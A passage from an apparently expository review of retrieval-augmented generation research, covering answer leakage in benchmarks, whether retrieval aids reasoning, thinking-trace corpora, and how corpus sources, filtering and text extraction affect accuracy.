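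Date filters are also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them on questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Pages that got past the filter revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Perplexity's filter depends on page metadata, which is sometimes missing, so the date test by Han and colleagues may have let some leaks through.

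Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face by testing the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and using a language model to judge whether each page it opened gave away the answer. They found leaked answers for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, and for between 1% and 8% of those in the other five benchmarks. Agents usually adopted a leaked answer soon after finding it. On MedQA, 8% of their provisional answers were right just before they found the leak and 90% just after, counting a missing answer as wrong.

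The paper's abstract reports inflation of up to 4%. This matches the gap on its HLE subset between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search returned no benchmark-related links (20.8%). But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and a link to a benchmark site often doesn't expose the answer. The agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most.

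Finding the answer online also matters less when the model can already get the question right without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Developers' own checks can miss leaks too. Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of whether an agent can find obscure facts online, after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the version with several agents, the new check flagged 11 answers, and 8 were still right when Anthropic reran the questions with the leaks removed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, and 5 of 11 flagged answers stayed right. These corrections cover only the leaks that the earlier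 check missed.

### Questions newer than the corpus

A corpus cannot contain copies of questions written after it was collected. Arabzadeh and colleagues therefore tested retrieval on the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, which are newer than the problem collections behind their corpus of model-written reasoning. They also filtered the corpus with a Jaccard threshold of 0.05, which removed about 1.8% of it. Retrieval still raised GPT-5's score from 86.7% to as much as 93.3%, a gain of four correct answers on 60 problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 18 more correctly. New contest problems can still resemble old ones, but using a similar solved problem is a legitimate benefit of retrieval.

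*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the same idea to live search, with questions based on facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. The Decoder attributes the drop to models being unable to rely on memory, but fewer leaked answers online may also contribute. Since models know almost none of these answers beforehand, nearly all of their score with search is a gain from retrieval.

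### How much leakage can account for

Leaked answers can raise a model's score by at most s·(1 − c), where s is the share of questions that leaked and c is the share of those the model would answer correctly without retrieval. The table uses the model's overall accuracy without retrieval for c, which assumes that leaked questions are about as hard as the others. MedXpertQA is a set of specialist medical exam questions.

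| Benchmark and reader | Leaked share | Without retrieval | Retrieval gain | Most that leaks could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 6.4B model | 14.1% | 48.7% | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| MMLU, 77.8B model | 14.1% | 76.3% | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 48.7% | 8.1 points | 16.4 points |
| MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch | 24.3% | 72.5% | 14.9 points | 6.7 points |
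| MedXpertQA, Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.9% | 28.5% | 12.2 points | 0.7 points |

Leaked test questions can't explain the gain on MedXpertQA, and they explain less than half of the gain on MedMCQA. The leak detector missed one case in six on another medical benchmark. If it had the same error rate on MedMCQA, the most that leaks could contribute to the gain there would rise only to about 8 points.

On MMLU, the known leaks could have produced about 60% of the gain in the same-data experiment. Filtering them out hardly changed the scores, so the leaks probably contributed much less. The models in that experiment had also trained on the leaked text, so their scores without retrieval may already have included some memorised answers.

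The MATH-500 result is less certain, because there are enough known leaks to explain the entire gain. The evidence against that explanation is that some improvement remained after filtering, and that MATH scores went up with the filtered CompactDS sources.

Paraphrases and translations of test questions have not been counted. They could explain the whole MMLU gain of the 6.4B model only if about 23% of the questions had a reworded copy that included the answer, passed the filter and reached the prompt, and the model used every one. That seems unlikely for a fixed corpus. Leakage is a bigger concern for live search with a small model, where even a filter that catches only exact wording removed more than half of the gain on MMLU and MMLU Pro.

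## Whether retrieval helps reasoning, and whether strong models still gain

When the corpus holds no copy of the question, the model has to use the passages it receives to work out an answer. For a factual question, it only has to find the right phrase. A competition problem or a graduate physics question takes several steps of reasoning, and many researchers came to believe that retrieved text helps little with those steps or even interferes with them. Arabzadeh and colleagues trace part of this belief to two studies of older models.

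### The sceptics' case

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, tested retrievers and readers separately. Each question in their main test came with up to 25 short statements, and answering it could take as many as 12 of them. One question asks what type of body Phobos is, and the answer follows from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a planet, and moons orbit planets. A retriever that ranks statements by their similarity to the question tends to pick those that mention Phobos, such as one about the origin of its name, and to miss the two needed statements that don't. Even when given the exact number of statements to pick, the best retriever reached an accuracy of only 47%.

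The reader models also had trouble. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, scored 28.6% lower with five statements from the best retriever than with only the statements it needed. This compares imperfect with perfect retrieval, so it doesn't show that retrieval is worse than none.

Results from BehnamGhader and colleagues suggest that the reader limits accuracy at least as much as the retriever does, although the researchers put more of the blame on the retriever. The retriever missed at least one necessary statement for about 85% of the 340 questions. Flan-T5 answered 19% of those questions correctly, and 34% of the questions for which the retriever found every necessary statement. In the accounting formula, h is 0.15, a is 34% and b is 19%, which gives an overall accuracy of about 21%. Perfect search would raise this only to 34% if a stayed the same.

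The scoring understated the readers' performance because it counted the words that an answer shared with the expected one. The largest Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored only 59.7 out of 100 when given a single statement containing the answer, and 51.8 when it had to combine statements. Having to reason therefore lowered its score by about eight points.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, studied a different method, the kNN language model. Before writing each word, the system searches a corpus for places where the preceding text resembles what the model has just read or written, and notes which word came next in each. It then mixes these words into the model's own prediction:

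p(w) = λ · p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(w),

where p_kNN is the prediction from the corpus and p_LM is the model's own. Geng and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3, with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as the base models. One corpus combined Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other consisted of 3,940 mathematics textbooks.

The method made the models better at predicting text similar to the corpus, and it helped on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. On reasoning tasks, it usually lowered scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general corpus and to 13.5% with the textbooks. Geng and colleagues describe the harm as significant, but most of the losses are under one percentage point. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3 8B fell from 42.7% to 42.3%.

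In another test, the right answer was always among the retrieved words. Accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, rose from 25.1% to 49.9%, so the system still failed about half the time. It can fail even when every retrieved example points to the right word. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 5% and a wrong word 60%. With λ, the weight given to retrieval, at 0.3, the right word ends up at 33.5% and the wrong one at 42%, so the wrong word is still more likely.

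A kNN model also never receives the passages as text, so it can't work out what follows from facts in two different articles, as the reader model in an ordinary RAG system can. The results from Geng and colleagues are good evidence that better text prediction need not bring better reasoning, but they are weak evidence about RAG.

### Results with a broader corpus

Lyu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers searched unsuitable corpora, either Wikipedia, which covers too little, or huge web collections, which were too unwieldy. They tested CompactDS with four instruction-tuned language models. One benchmark, AGI Eval, consists of questions from standardised exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for college and law school.

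The table shows accuracy without retrieval and with ten passages. The GPQA column combines the published scores for physics, chemistry and biology.

| Reader | MMLU, STEM subjects | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 66.8 | 39.8 → 53.1 | 56.2 → 58.9 | 46.9 → 55.9 | 29.9 → 32.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 59.8 | 32.6 → 42.8 | 48.6 → 52.9 | 13.4 → 16.3 | 28.6 → 31.0 |
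| Qwen3 8B | 73.2 → 79.5 | 49.4 → 60.6 | 65.1 → 67.3 | 56.3 → 60.3 | 37.9 → 37.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 → 78.6 | 57.8 → 65.4 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 72.3 → 77.0 | 61.2 → 57.1 |

Retrieval helped every reader on the first four benchmarks. The gains on AGI Eval were small, probably because many LSAT questions test logic or reading and already include the text needed to answer them.

MMLU Pro shows the largest gains, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning than they look. On the three exam benchmarks, the readers chose an option without writing out any reasoning. A passage that states an intermediate result gives such a reader a step it has no room to work out. Letting the models reason first might have produced some of the same improvement, but probably not all of it, since Fang and colleagues found that retrieval still helped Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU when the model reasoned before answering.

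MATH is the better test, because there the readers did write out their reasoning. With retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B solved 63 more of the 700 problems, and the 70B model solved 33 more. One problem gives the volume of a cylinder and asks for the volume of the sphere that fits exactly inside it. The search found a forum post deriving that the sphere has two-thirds of the cylinder's volume, so the reader only had to multiply. Here retrieval replaced part of the reasoning with a result that someone else had already worked out.

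The larger Llama, a much stronger model, gained fewer points than the smaller one, but it also had fewer errors to correct. Measured by the share of errors removed, it benefited almost as much. Retrieval removed 17% of each model's errors on MATH. On MMLU Pro, it removed 22% of the smaller model's errors and 18% of the larger one's.

### Losses on GPQA

The exception is GPQA, where Llama 3.3 70B answered 18 fewer of the 448 questions correctly with retrieval. Its score fell in all three subjects, from 64.2% to 62.0% in physics, from 78.2% to 73.1% in biology and from 50.8% to 45.4% in chemistry. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports consistent improvements on all benchmarks and model sizes.

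Lyu and colleagues suggest that the 70B model reasons so much better than the 8B model that it no longer needs the passages. This could explain why it gained nothing, but not why its score fell. A simpler explanation follows from the accounting formula. Since the answers to GPQA questions are hard to look up, h is probably low and most of the passages are hard negatives. The 8B model scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so it has few right answers that distracting passages could turn wrong. The 70B model starts with 274 right answers, and a net loss of one in fifteen of them is enough to produce the fall.

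The GPQA results are also unstable. The 2025 version of the paper gives relative gains of 14% on GPQA and 19% on MATH for the 8B model. In the version that Lyu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, the gains are 26% on GPQA and 14% on MATH. The gains on MMLU and MMLU Pro changed by only one percentage point.

Retrieval can still raise a strong model's score on these questions. Lyu and colleagues also tested QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Passages from CompactDS raised its score on GPQA Diamond from 58.1% to 63.1%, or ten more correct answers out of 198, and on MATH-500 from 91.0% to 93.2%, or 11 more out of 500. With passages from Google Search, it scored 63.1% on GPQA Diamond and 94.0% on MATH-500.

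They compare these results with Search-o1, an agent built on the same model that decides for itself when to search. Its published scores are 63.6% on GPQA Diamond and 86.4% on MATH-500, so a single search before answering appears to do as well on GPQA Diamond and much better on MATH-500. However, the Search-o1 team measured only 83.2% on MATH-500 without retrieval, compared with 91.0% here. The agent therefore gained 3.2 points from retrieval, slightly more than QwQ gained from CompactDS. The difference in final MATH-500 scores comes from how the two teams ran the model rather than how they searched.

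### Retrieving another model's reasoning

Arabzadeh and colleagues think the sceptics blamed retrieval for a problem with the corpus. A textbook or web page usually gives a finished result, whereas someone stuck on a problem needs to know how to approach it. So they built a corpus from thinking traces, the long working notes that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. A reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2 wrote traces for about 59,000 problems, roughly 90% of them in mathematics. For each new question, the system retrieved three texts and prompted the model answering it to use any helpful hints and strategies in them.

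The readers were GPT-5, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. The table shows how many of the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests each solved. Tavily is a commercial web search service. The last three rows use rewritten traces.

| Corpus | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 52 | 47 | 32 |
| Random passages | 52 | 44 | 32 |
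| Mathematical web pages | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| Stack Exchange forums | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| GitHub code | 55 | 46 | 36 |
| CompactDS | 53 | 48 | 35 |
| Tavily web search | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Whole traces | 52 | 44 | 44 |
| Traces in 512-token pieces | 55 | 51 | 48 |
| Traces rewritten as steps | 55 | 49 | 44 |
| Traces rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 56 | 49 | 46 |
| Traces rewritten as core ideas | 53 | 50 | 50 |

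Among the web and reference corpora, CompactDS gave each of the three readers one to three more correct answers, while mathematical web pages made all three worse. Random passages helped none of them, which is further evidence that a longer prompt doesn't improve answers just by giving the model more computation.

Retrieving traces cut into pieces helped all three readers, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 rose from 86.7% to 91.7%, a gain of only three questions. Even if retrieval had corrected three answers and made no correct answers wrong, a result that lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. Retrieving GitHub code, which has little to do with contest mathematics, raised GPT-5's score just as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 16 more questions correctly, a gain that is much harder to attribute to chance.

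Arabzadeh and colleagues describe each AIME score as an average over eight attempts, but every published score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60. Averages over eight attempts would normally include fractions of a problem, so the scores may be noisier than the description suggests.

On the other two benchmarks, the gains were small for all three readers. The best trace corpus for each reader added 3.5 to 4 points on GPQA Diamond (seven or eight questions) and 2.9 to 3.5 points on 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Choosing the best of five versions after seeing the scores makes these gains look larger than they are. On LiveCodeBench, CompactDS raised GPT-5's score as much as any of the traces did.

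A few results look more like technical faults than effects of the retrieved text. Passages from Stack Exchange cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA Diamond from 70.7% to 34.3%, but lowered the other reader models' scores by only half a point each. If the passages were that misleading, we would expect the other models' scores to drop sharply too.

### Three ways to rewrite a trace

Whole traces average 1,641 words and are full of false starts, and they helped only Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME. Arabzadeh and colleagues therefore had a small model rewrite each trace in three ways, for about $65 in total.

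One of their example problems is to find the number of coins n, given that the probability of at most one tail is 3/16. The original trace is 3,867 tokens long.

The first method turns the trace into at most seven steps. For the coin problem, the steps are to write the probability as (1 + n)/2ⁿ, set it equal to 3/16, try whole numbers until n = 5 works, and check that the expression keeps falling as n grows, so no other solution exists. This version takes 391 tokens.

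The second method summarises the solution at three levels: an outline, the key decisions, and a single insight. For the coin problem, the insight is to turn the condition into an equation that a search over whole numbers can solve.

The third method lists mistakes a solver might make, along with why they are tempting and how to catch them, and gives only a brief note on the correct approach. The mistakes listed for the coin problem include assuming without proof that there is only one solution, and forgetting that the single tail can fall on any of the n coins.

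No version was best for every model. On AIME, GPT-5 scored highest with the list of mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the core ideas, and GPT-OSS-120B with the original text split into pieces. Most of the differences are only one to four questions, which is too small to rank the versions.

Rewriting mattered more for weaker models. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. Unedited pieces of traces raised two models' scores by one or two points and lowered the other two by about as much. Traces rewritten as step-by-step text raised all four scores by 6.8 to 13.6 points over no retrieval.

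Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, rose from 45.9% to 53.5%. This 7.6-point gain is no larger than the 9 points that Lyu and colleagues obtained on MATH with the same model and ordinary text from CompactDS. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different numbers of passages and perhaps different samples of problems. Still, it suggests that traces have no special advantage for a small model, which may lack the formulas and standard results that textbooks supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash can probably produce those without retrieval, and it gained far more from traces than from CompactDS.

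### Which part of the trace helps

To test whether the reasoning itself matters, Arabzadeh and colleagues built another corpus from the same model's final outputs for the same problems, without the working notes. They also had two other models, QwQ 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write traces for those problems. The table again shows the number of AIME problems solved out of 60.

| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
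|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 47 | 32 |
| Final outputs from Gemini 2 | 49 | 50 | 41 |
| Traces from Gemini 2 | 55 | 51 | 48 |
| Traces from QwQ 32B | 52 | 47 | 41 |
| Traces from GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 48 | 27 |

Traces did better than final outputs for all three readers, although for GPT-OSS-120B the difference was a single problem. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, final outputs alone provided nine of the 16 extra answers, so more than half of its gain did not require the traces. On LiveCodeBench, final outputs raised its score from 45.1% to 56.4%, well above the 48.0% it reached with traces. A finished program for a similar task may be more useful than notes on how to write one.

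Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48 problems with traces from Gemini 2 but 27 with traces from GPT-OSS-120B, fewer than it solved without retrieval. GPT-OSS-120B is better than Gemini 2 at solving problems without retrieval, so a strong solver doesn't necessarily write traces that help another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash may follow traces from an older model in its own family more easily, but GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B also did best with Gemini 2's traces.

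### Knowledge or a worked example

Researchers have long put worked examples in prompts to show a model how to approach a task. Thinking-trace retrieval does the same, but uses search to pick examples that suit each question. It works like ordinary RAG, though the retrieved text serves more as a demonstration than as a source of missing facts. AIME problems require only secondary-school mathematics, and the hard part is finding an approach that works.

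One AIME problem from 2026 shows that retrieved text may help even if it doesn't contain the key step of the solution. In the problem, two sets of whole numbers are cousins if they have no element in common and their elements can be paired so that each pair differs by 1. The task is to find the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all eight attempts without retrieval and succeeded in seven of eight with the lists of mistakes. The retrieved lists concerned other problems about sets and included advice such as testing claims on concrete cases. The published extract does not give the key step, which is to split the set into separate runs of numbers and multiply the number of possibilities for each run.

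This makes a transfer of knowledge unlikely in that case. A simpler explanation is that the hints helped the model finish within the length limit. Each model could write at most 16,000 tokens, and all eight failed attempts broke off in mid-sentence, so part of the gain on AIME may come from reaching a solution sooner. The evidence from costs is mixed. With the best rewritten traces, GPT-5 cost about 15% less per question than without retrieval, despite the longer prompt, so it must have written less. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost more, although this is an average over all three benchmarks and AIME may have differed. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the limit explains part of the gain.

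The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen traces. The random passages came from the web and reference corpora, so they show only that irrelevant web text doesn't help. If three random traces worked almost as well as the retrieved ones, the benefit would come mostly from seeing careful reasoning of any kind rather than from the search.

The recovery view fits these results best of the three explanations for the gain. An older model wrote the traces, and the newer readers could probably have produced many of the same approaches without them. The retrieved text may prompt a reader to use a method that it could already use but would not otherwise have tried.

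### Frontier models with and without tools

Most of the benchmarks in these studies are now too easy to show whether the strongest models gain from retrieval. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. That leaves eight wrong answers, so even perfect retrieval could add only four points.

Models still have room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. The trade publication R&D World (2026) collected scores with and without tools from the developers' own documents, including Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also developed the other two Claude models, and OpenAI developed GPT-5.5.

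| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |

Models that score higher without tools gain less from them. The gains are more even when measured as a share of the errors each model made without tools. Tools removed 18% of the errors for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, 16% for Opus 4.8 and 13% for Mythos 5. The test has 2,500 questions, so even the smallest gain is more than 130 correct answers, too many to be due to chance.

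These differences don't measure the retrieval gain, however, because "tools" covers more than search. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview on the benchmark, lists web search, fetching of web pages, code execution and context compaction. With code execution, a model can calculate exactly or simulate a problem without looking anything up. With compaction, it replaces its earlier work with a summary after every 50,000 tokens, so it can continue for up to 3 million. Any of these could have produced part of the 7.9 points.

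Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if a check confirmed that the model had taken it from such a source. This reduces the risk of leaked answers but can lower the score with tools, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

To isolate the effect of retrieval, a developer would have to run the same model with and without search, keeping the token limit the same and code execution available both times. None of these sources reports such a test. The comparison in OpenAI's announcement gives no scores without tools for this exam. With tools, it lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra with tools thus scores slightly below Mythos 5 without them, although test conditions differ between developers.

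Strong models still gain most from search when the answer is too recent for them to have learned it, as on LiveBrowseComp.

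## What the size, sources and cleaning of the corpus contribute

Retrieval can supply a fact only if the corpus contains it. Researchers often describe a corpus as high or low in quality, a term that covers several properties that can vary independently. Coverage is whether the corpus contains the information a question needs. Match is whether its texts are the right kind for the questions, such as textbooks for an exam. Cleanliness is how much of an original page survives conversion to plain text. Size is the amount of text, and a larger corpus helps mainly when it improves coverage.

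### Filtering the web

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies most of the text in MassiveDS, the trillion-token corpus. Lyu and colleagues suspected that much of it was unnecessary for retrieval. For CompactDS, they kept C4, a small cleaned selection of web pages, and the DCLM pages that a classifier rated highly for educational value. This cut the web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They then added books, educational texts, academic papers, mathematics, code, Wikipedia and forum posts, bringing the total to 380 billion words.

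Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 68.9% on MMLU without retrieval, 73.6% with passages from MassiveDS and 75.2% with passages from CompactDS. These averages weight the published subject scores by the number of questions. CompactDS has about a third as much text as MassiveDS and needs 0.5 terabytes of memory instead of 12.4.

The filter probably didn't produce the 1.6-point advantage. CompactDS got that score with ten passages in the prompt, and the paper doesn't give the number of passages for MassiveDS. With three passages, CompactDS scored 74.1%. Without its educational texts, a kind of material MassiveDS lacks, it scored 73.2%. The filter thus removed four-fifths of the web text with little or no loss on MMLU, and the improvement could come entirely from the added textbooks and the longer prompt.

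### Twelve sources, one at a time

Lyu and colleagues also searched each of the twelve sources separately, with three passages per question. In the table, the average covers the three benchmarks shown plus MMLU and AGI Eval, and the GPQA column combines the published scores for its three subjects. The paper gives no size for educational texts, so their share is calculated by subtracting the other sources from the total.

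| Source | Share of passages | MMLU Pro | MATH | GPQA | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 39.8 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics | 2% | 44.1 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 51.6 |
| Educational texts | 15% | 47.4 | 45.9 | 34.4 | 51.3 |
| Filtered web pages | 48% | 45.1 | 45.9 | 29.9 | 50.0 |
| Books | 4% | 44.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 49.9 |
| Open-access papers | 11% | 42.3 | 45.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 |
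| Wikipedia, 2023 copy | 3% | 43.0 | 48.4 | 30.1 | 49.4 |
| Reddit | 3% | 41.4 | 45.9 | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 1% | 41.9 | 46.1 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 3% | 41.0 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 48.9 |
| GitHub code | 5% | 40.4 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 48.4 |
| PubMed | 3% | 40.7 | 44.9 | 30.6 | 48.4 |
| Preprints | 2% | 39.5 | 45.7 | 28.8 | 48.0 |
| All sources | 100% | 47.7 | 50.3 | 29.9 | 52.2 |

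Mathematics makes up less than 2% of the passages but has the highest average score of any single source. That score comes from an exact search. With the approximate search used for most of the other sources, mathematics averages 50.7, slightly below educational texts.

The 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the usual corpus in RAG research, raises the average score here by only 0.7 points and lowers scores on MATH and AGI Eval. This supports the researchers' view that Wikipedia covers too little for hard exams.

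In the results of Lyu and colleagues, all sources together average less than a point above the best single source, and a single well-matched source often does as well on a particular benchmark. Educational texts alone account for 7.6 of the 7.9 points gained on MMLU Pro. Mathematics alone beats the full mixture on MATH, though its exact search may explain part of that lead. Lyu and colleagues call diversity of sources critical, but their figures support the narrower claim that a mixed corpus is most useful when the questions vary and nobody knows in advance which source they will need. The single sources might compare differently under the full search procedure with ten passages, which raises the mixture's average to 55.1.

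In another test, the researchers excluded one source at a time from the mixture. Without mathematics, the average fell from 52.2 to 51.0, and without educational texts it fell to 51.5. Web pages make up nearly half of the passages, but excluding them lowered the average only to 51.8. Excluding any one of seven other sources changed the average by 0.1 points or less. Some of those sources may be redundant rather than useless, since the mixture has two copies of Wikipedia and excluding one leaves the other.

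Excluding the open-access papers raised the average to 53.0, almost entirely because 15 more GPQA answers were right. Yet searching only those papers tied for the best GPQA score in the table, with 20 more right answers than without retrieval. The papers may help when searched alone but displace better passages when combined with other sources. Small changes in the prompt may also shift GPQA scores by several points, in which case these scores are weak evidence about any one source.

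### Matched text against more text

Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on parts of MassiveDS with Llama 2 7B, mostly on questions that depend more on facts.

| Corpus | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 | 36.6 | 45.8 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 72.6 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia, 2022 copy | 72.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| Books | 70.5 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 48.3 |
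| Open-access papers | 65.6 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 65.5 | 26.4 | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| PubMed | 64.5 | 26.7 | 37.8 | 46.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 64.7 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 46.2 |
| GitHub code | 64.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| Preprints | 62.3 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| All of MassiveDS | 77.0 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 49.3 |

On Natural Questions, retrieving from the 2018 Wikipedia gives the same score as retrieving from the full 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2018 copy is ideal for this benchmark because annotators took the answers from Wikipedia as it stood that year. TriviaQA also draws on the wider web, and retrieving from the full corpus scores 4.1 points higher there than retrieving from the better copy of Wikipedia.

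A corpus on the same subject as an exam isn't always the most useful one. On the MedQA exam, general books helped more than PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature. One plausible reason is that medical exams test established knowledge, which books explain but readers of research articles are often expected to have already. The form of the text can also matter, as it did with the reasoning traces that helped with contest mathematics.

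The retriever helps match sources to questions. When Shao and colleagues searched all of MassiveDS, the top results for Natural Questions came disproportionately from Wikipedia and web pages, while those for MedQA came disproportionately from scientific papers. Unsuitable text therefore does limited harm in a large mixture, because the search mostly passes over it. None of the tests used the general web pages alone, although these make up 83% of MassiveDS.

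### CompactDS against Google

With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, CompactDS averaged 55.1 on the five benchmarks and Google Search averaged 51.3, although Google indexes far more of the web than any research corpus contains. CompactDS led by 10.3 points on MMLU Pro and 4.5 on MATH, while Google led by 0.8 on AGI Eval. With the stronger QwQ 32B as the reader, the two were about equal.

Much of Google's coverage never reached the prompt, because Lyu and colleagues used only the first ten results for each question and many pages failed to load or blocked automated visitors. Their oracle reranker, which has access to the correct answer, roughly indicates how much useful text remained. When it picked the best three of up to 100 passages, Llama reached 48.2% on MMLU Pro with Google's passages and 63.1% with those from CompactDS, although Google's were twice as long.

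One result in the paper seems to contradict this, but it is probably a misprint. For the test in which a model first split each question into simpler searches, the paper lists Google's score on the STEM subjects of MMLU as 72.5%, well above the 66.8% for CompactDS. The average printed in the same row fits a score of 62.5% instead.

Adding Google's results to CompactDS raised scores on MMLU Pro, MATH and GPQA by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, or about 12 questions out of more than 2,500. Google's clearest contribution may be PDF files, such as lecture notes and solved problem sets, which CompactDS largely lacks. Llama scored 34.6% on GPQA with PDFs alone and 31.9% with web pages alone. The difference is only 12 questions, but it is consistent with the strong results for educational texts.

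### What extraction loses

A corpus can include the right page and still lack the answer, because the program that converts pages to plain text may discard it. Fang and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by changing only the corpus and keeping the reader, the reranker and the number of passages (six) the same. Llama 3.1 8B scores only 1.5% on SimpleQA without retrieval, so nearly all its right answers with retrieval come from a passage. More than 70% of SimpleQA's answers are on Wikipedia.

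| Corpus | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Wikimedia's text of Wikipedia, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| OLM's text of Wikipedia, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| The researchers' own extraction, June 2025 | 69.0% |
| Their extraction plus all their other sources | 73.7% |
| Their extraction plus the other pages cited in SimpleQA | 85.2% |

Many researchers use the versions of Wikipedia prepared by Wikimedia, which runs the site, and by OLM, a public project that prepares web text for language models. According to Fang and colleagues, existing versions often leave out tables, bulleted lists and info boxes, the panels beside an article that give details such as a person's date of birth. SimpleQA's questions are about this kind of fact. If an article lists a prize's winners only in a table, a search may find the right article but return a passage that names none of them.

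To keep these elements, the researchers started from the web pages themselves. They removed scripts, images and links, then used a small language model, ReaderLM-v2, to turn what was left into structured text.

The two versions from June 2025 differ by 9.9 points. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of extraction than the full improvement of 13.6 points, which also reflects Wikimedia text that was 19 months older. Some of the 9.9 points may come from coverage, since the researchers took their pages from their own web crawl, which may have contained a different set of articles.

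The last two rows separate the effect of coverage from that of size. Adding all the other sources, more than a trillion tokens, raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Adding the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA cites for its answers raised it by 16.2 points. Few of those pages were in Common Crawl, so filtering that archive differently could not have supplied most of them. The 85.2% result indicates how much missing pages reduce accuracy, but a real system would be unlikely to reach it because a developer can't know in advance which pages future questions will need.

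Extraction also affects live search. Lyu and colleagues tried three programs for reading the web pages that Google returned. On MATH, the reader scored 51.6%, 48.6% or 46.7% depending on the program. The lowest score was no better than the 46.9% it scored without retrieval. The simplest program gave the best result on MATH, but the other two, which load each page in a browser and so should capture more of its content, did slightly better on GPQA. No program was best on all the benchmarks, so a developer would have to test them on the intended questions.

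### Good training data and good corpora

Developers have put much more work into filtering training data than into filtering retrieval corpora, and filters that suit one may not suit the other. Fang and colleagues compared two web collections that other teams had built for training: DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, which was selected for educational value. DCLM is the better of the two for training. In published tests, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% on MMLU after training on a trillion tokens from DCLM, and 42.9% after training on the same number from FineWeb-Edu.

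The two collections worked about equally well as retrieval corpora. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5% on MMLU with passages from DCLM and 75.2% with passages from FineWeb-Edu, or 76.4% and 76.6% with a reranker. These differences are too small to show that FineWeb-Edu is better, whereas training on the two collections produced a large gap. FineWeb-Edu matched DCLM with about a quarter as much text.

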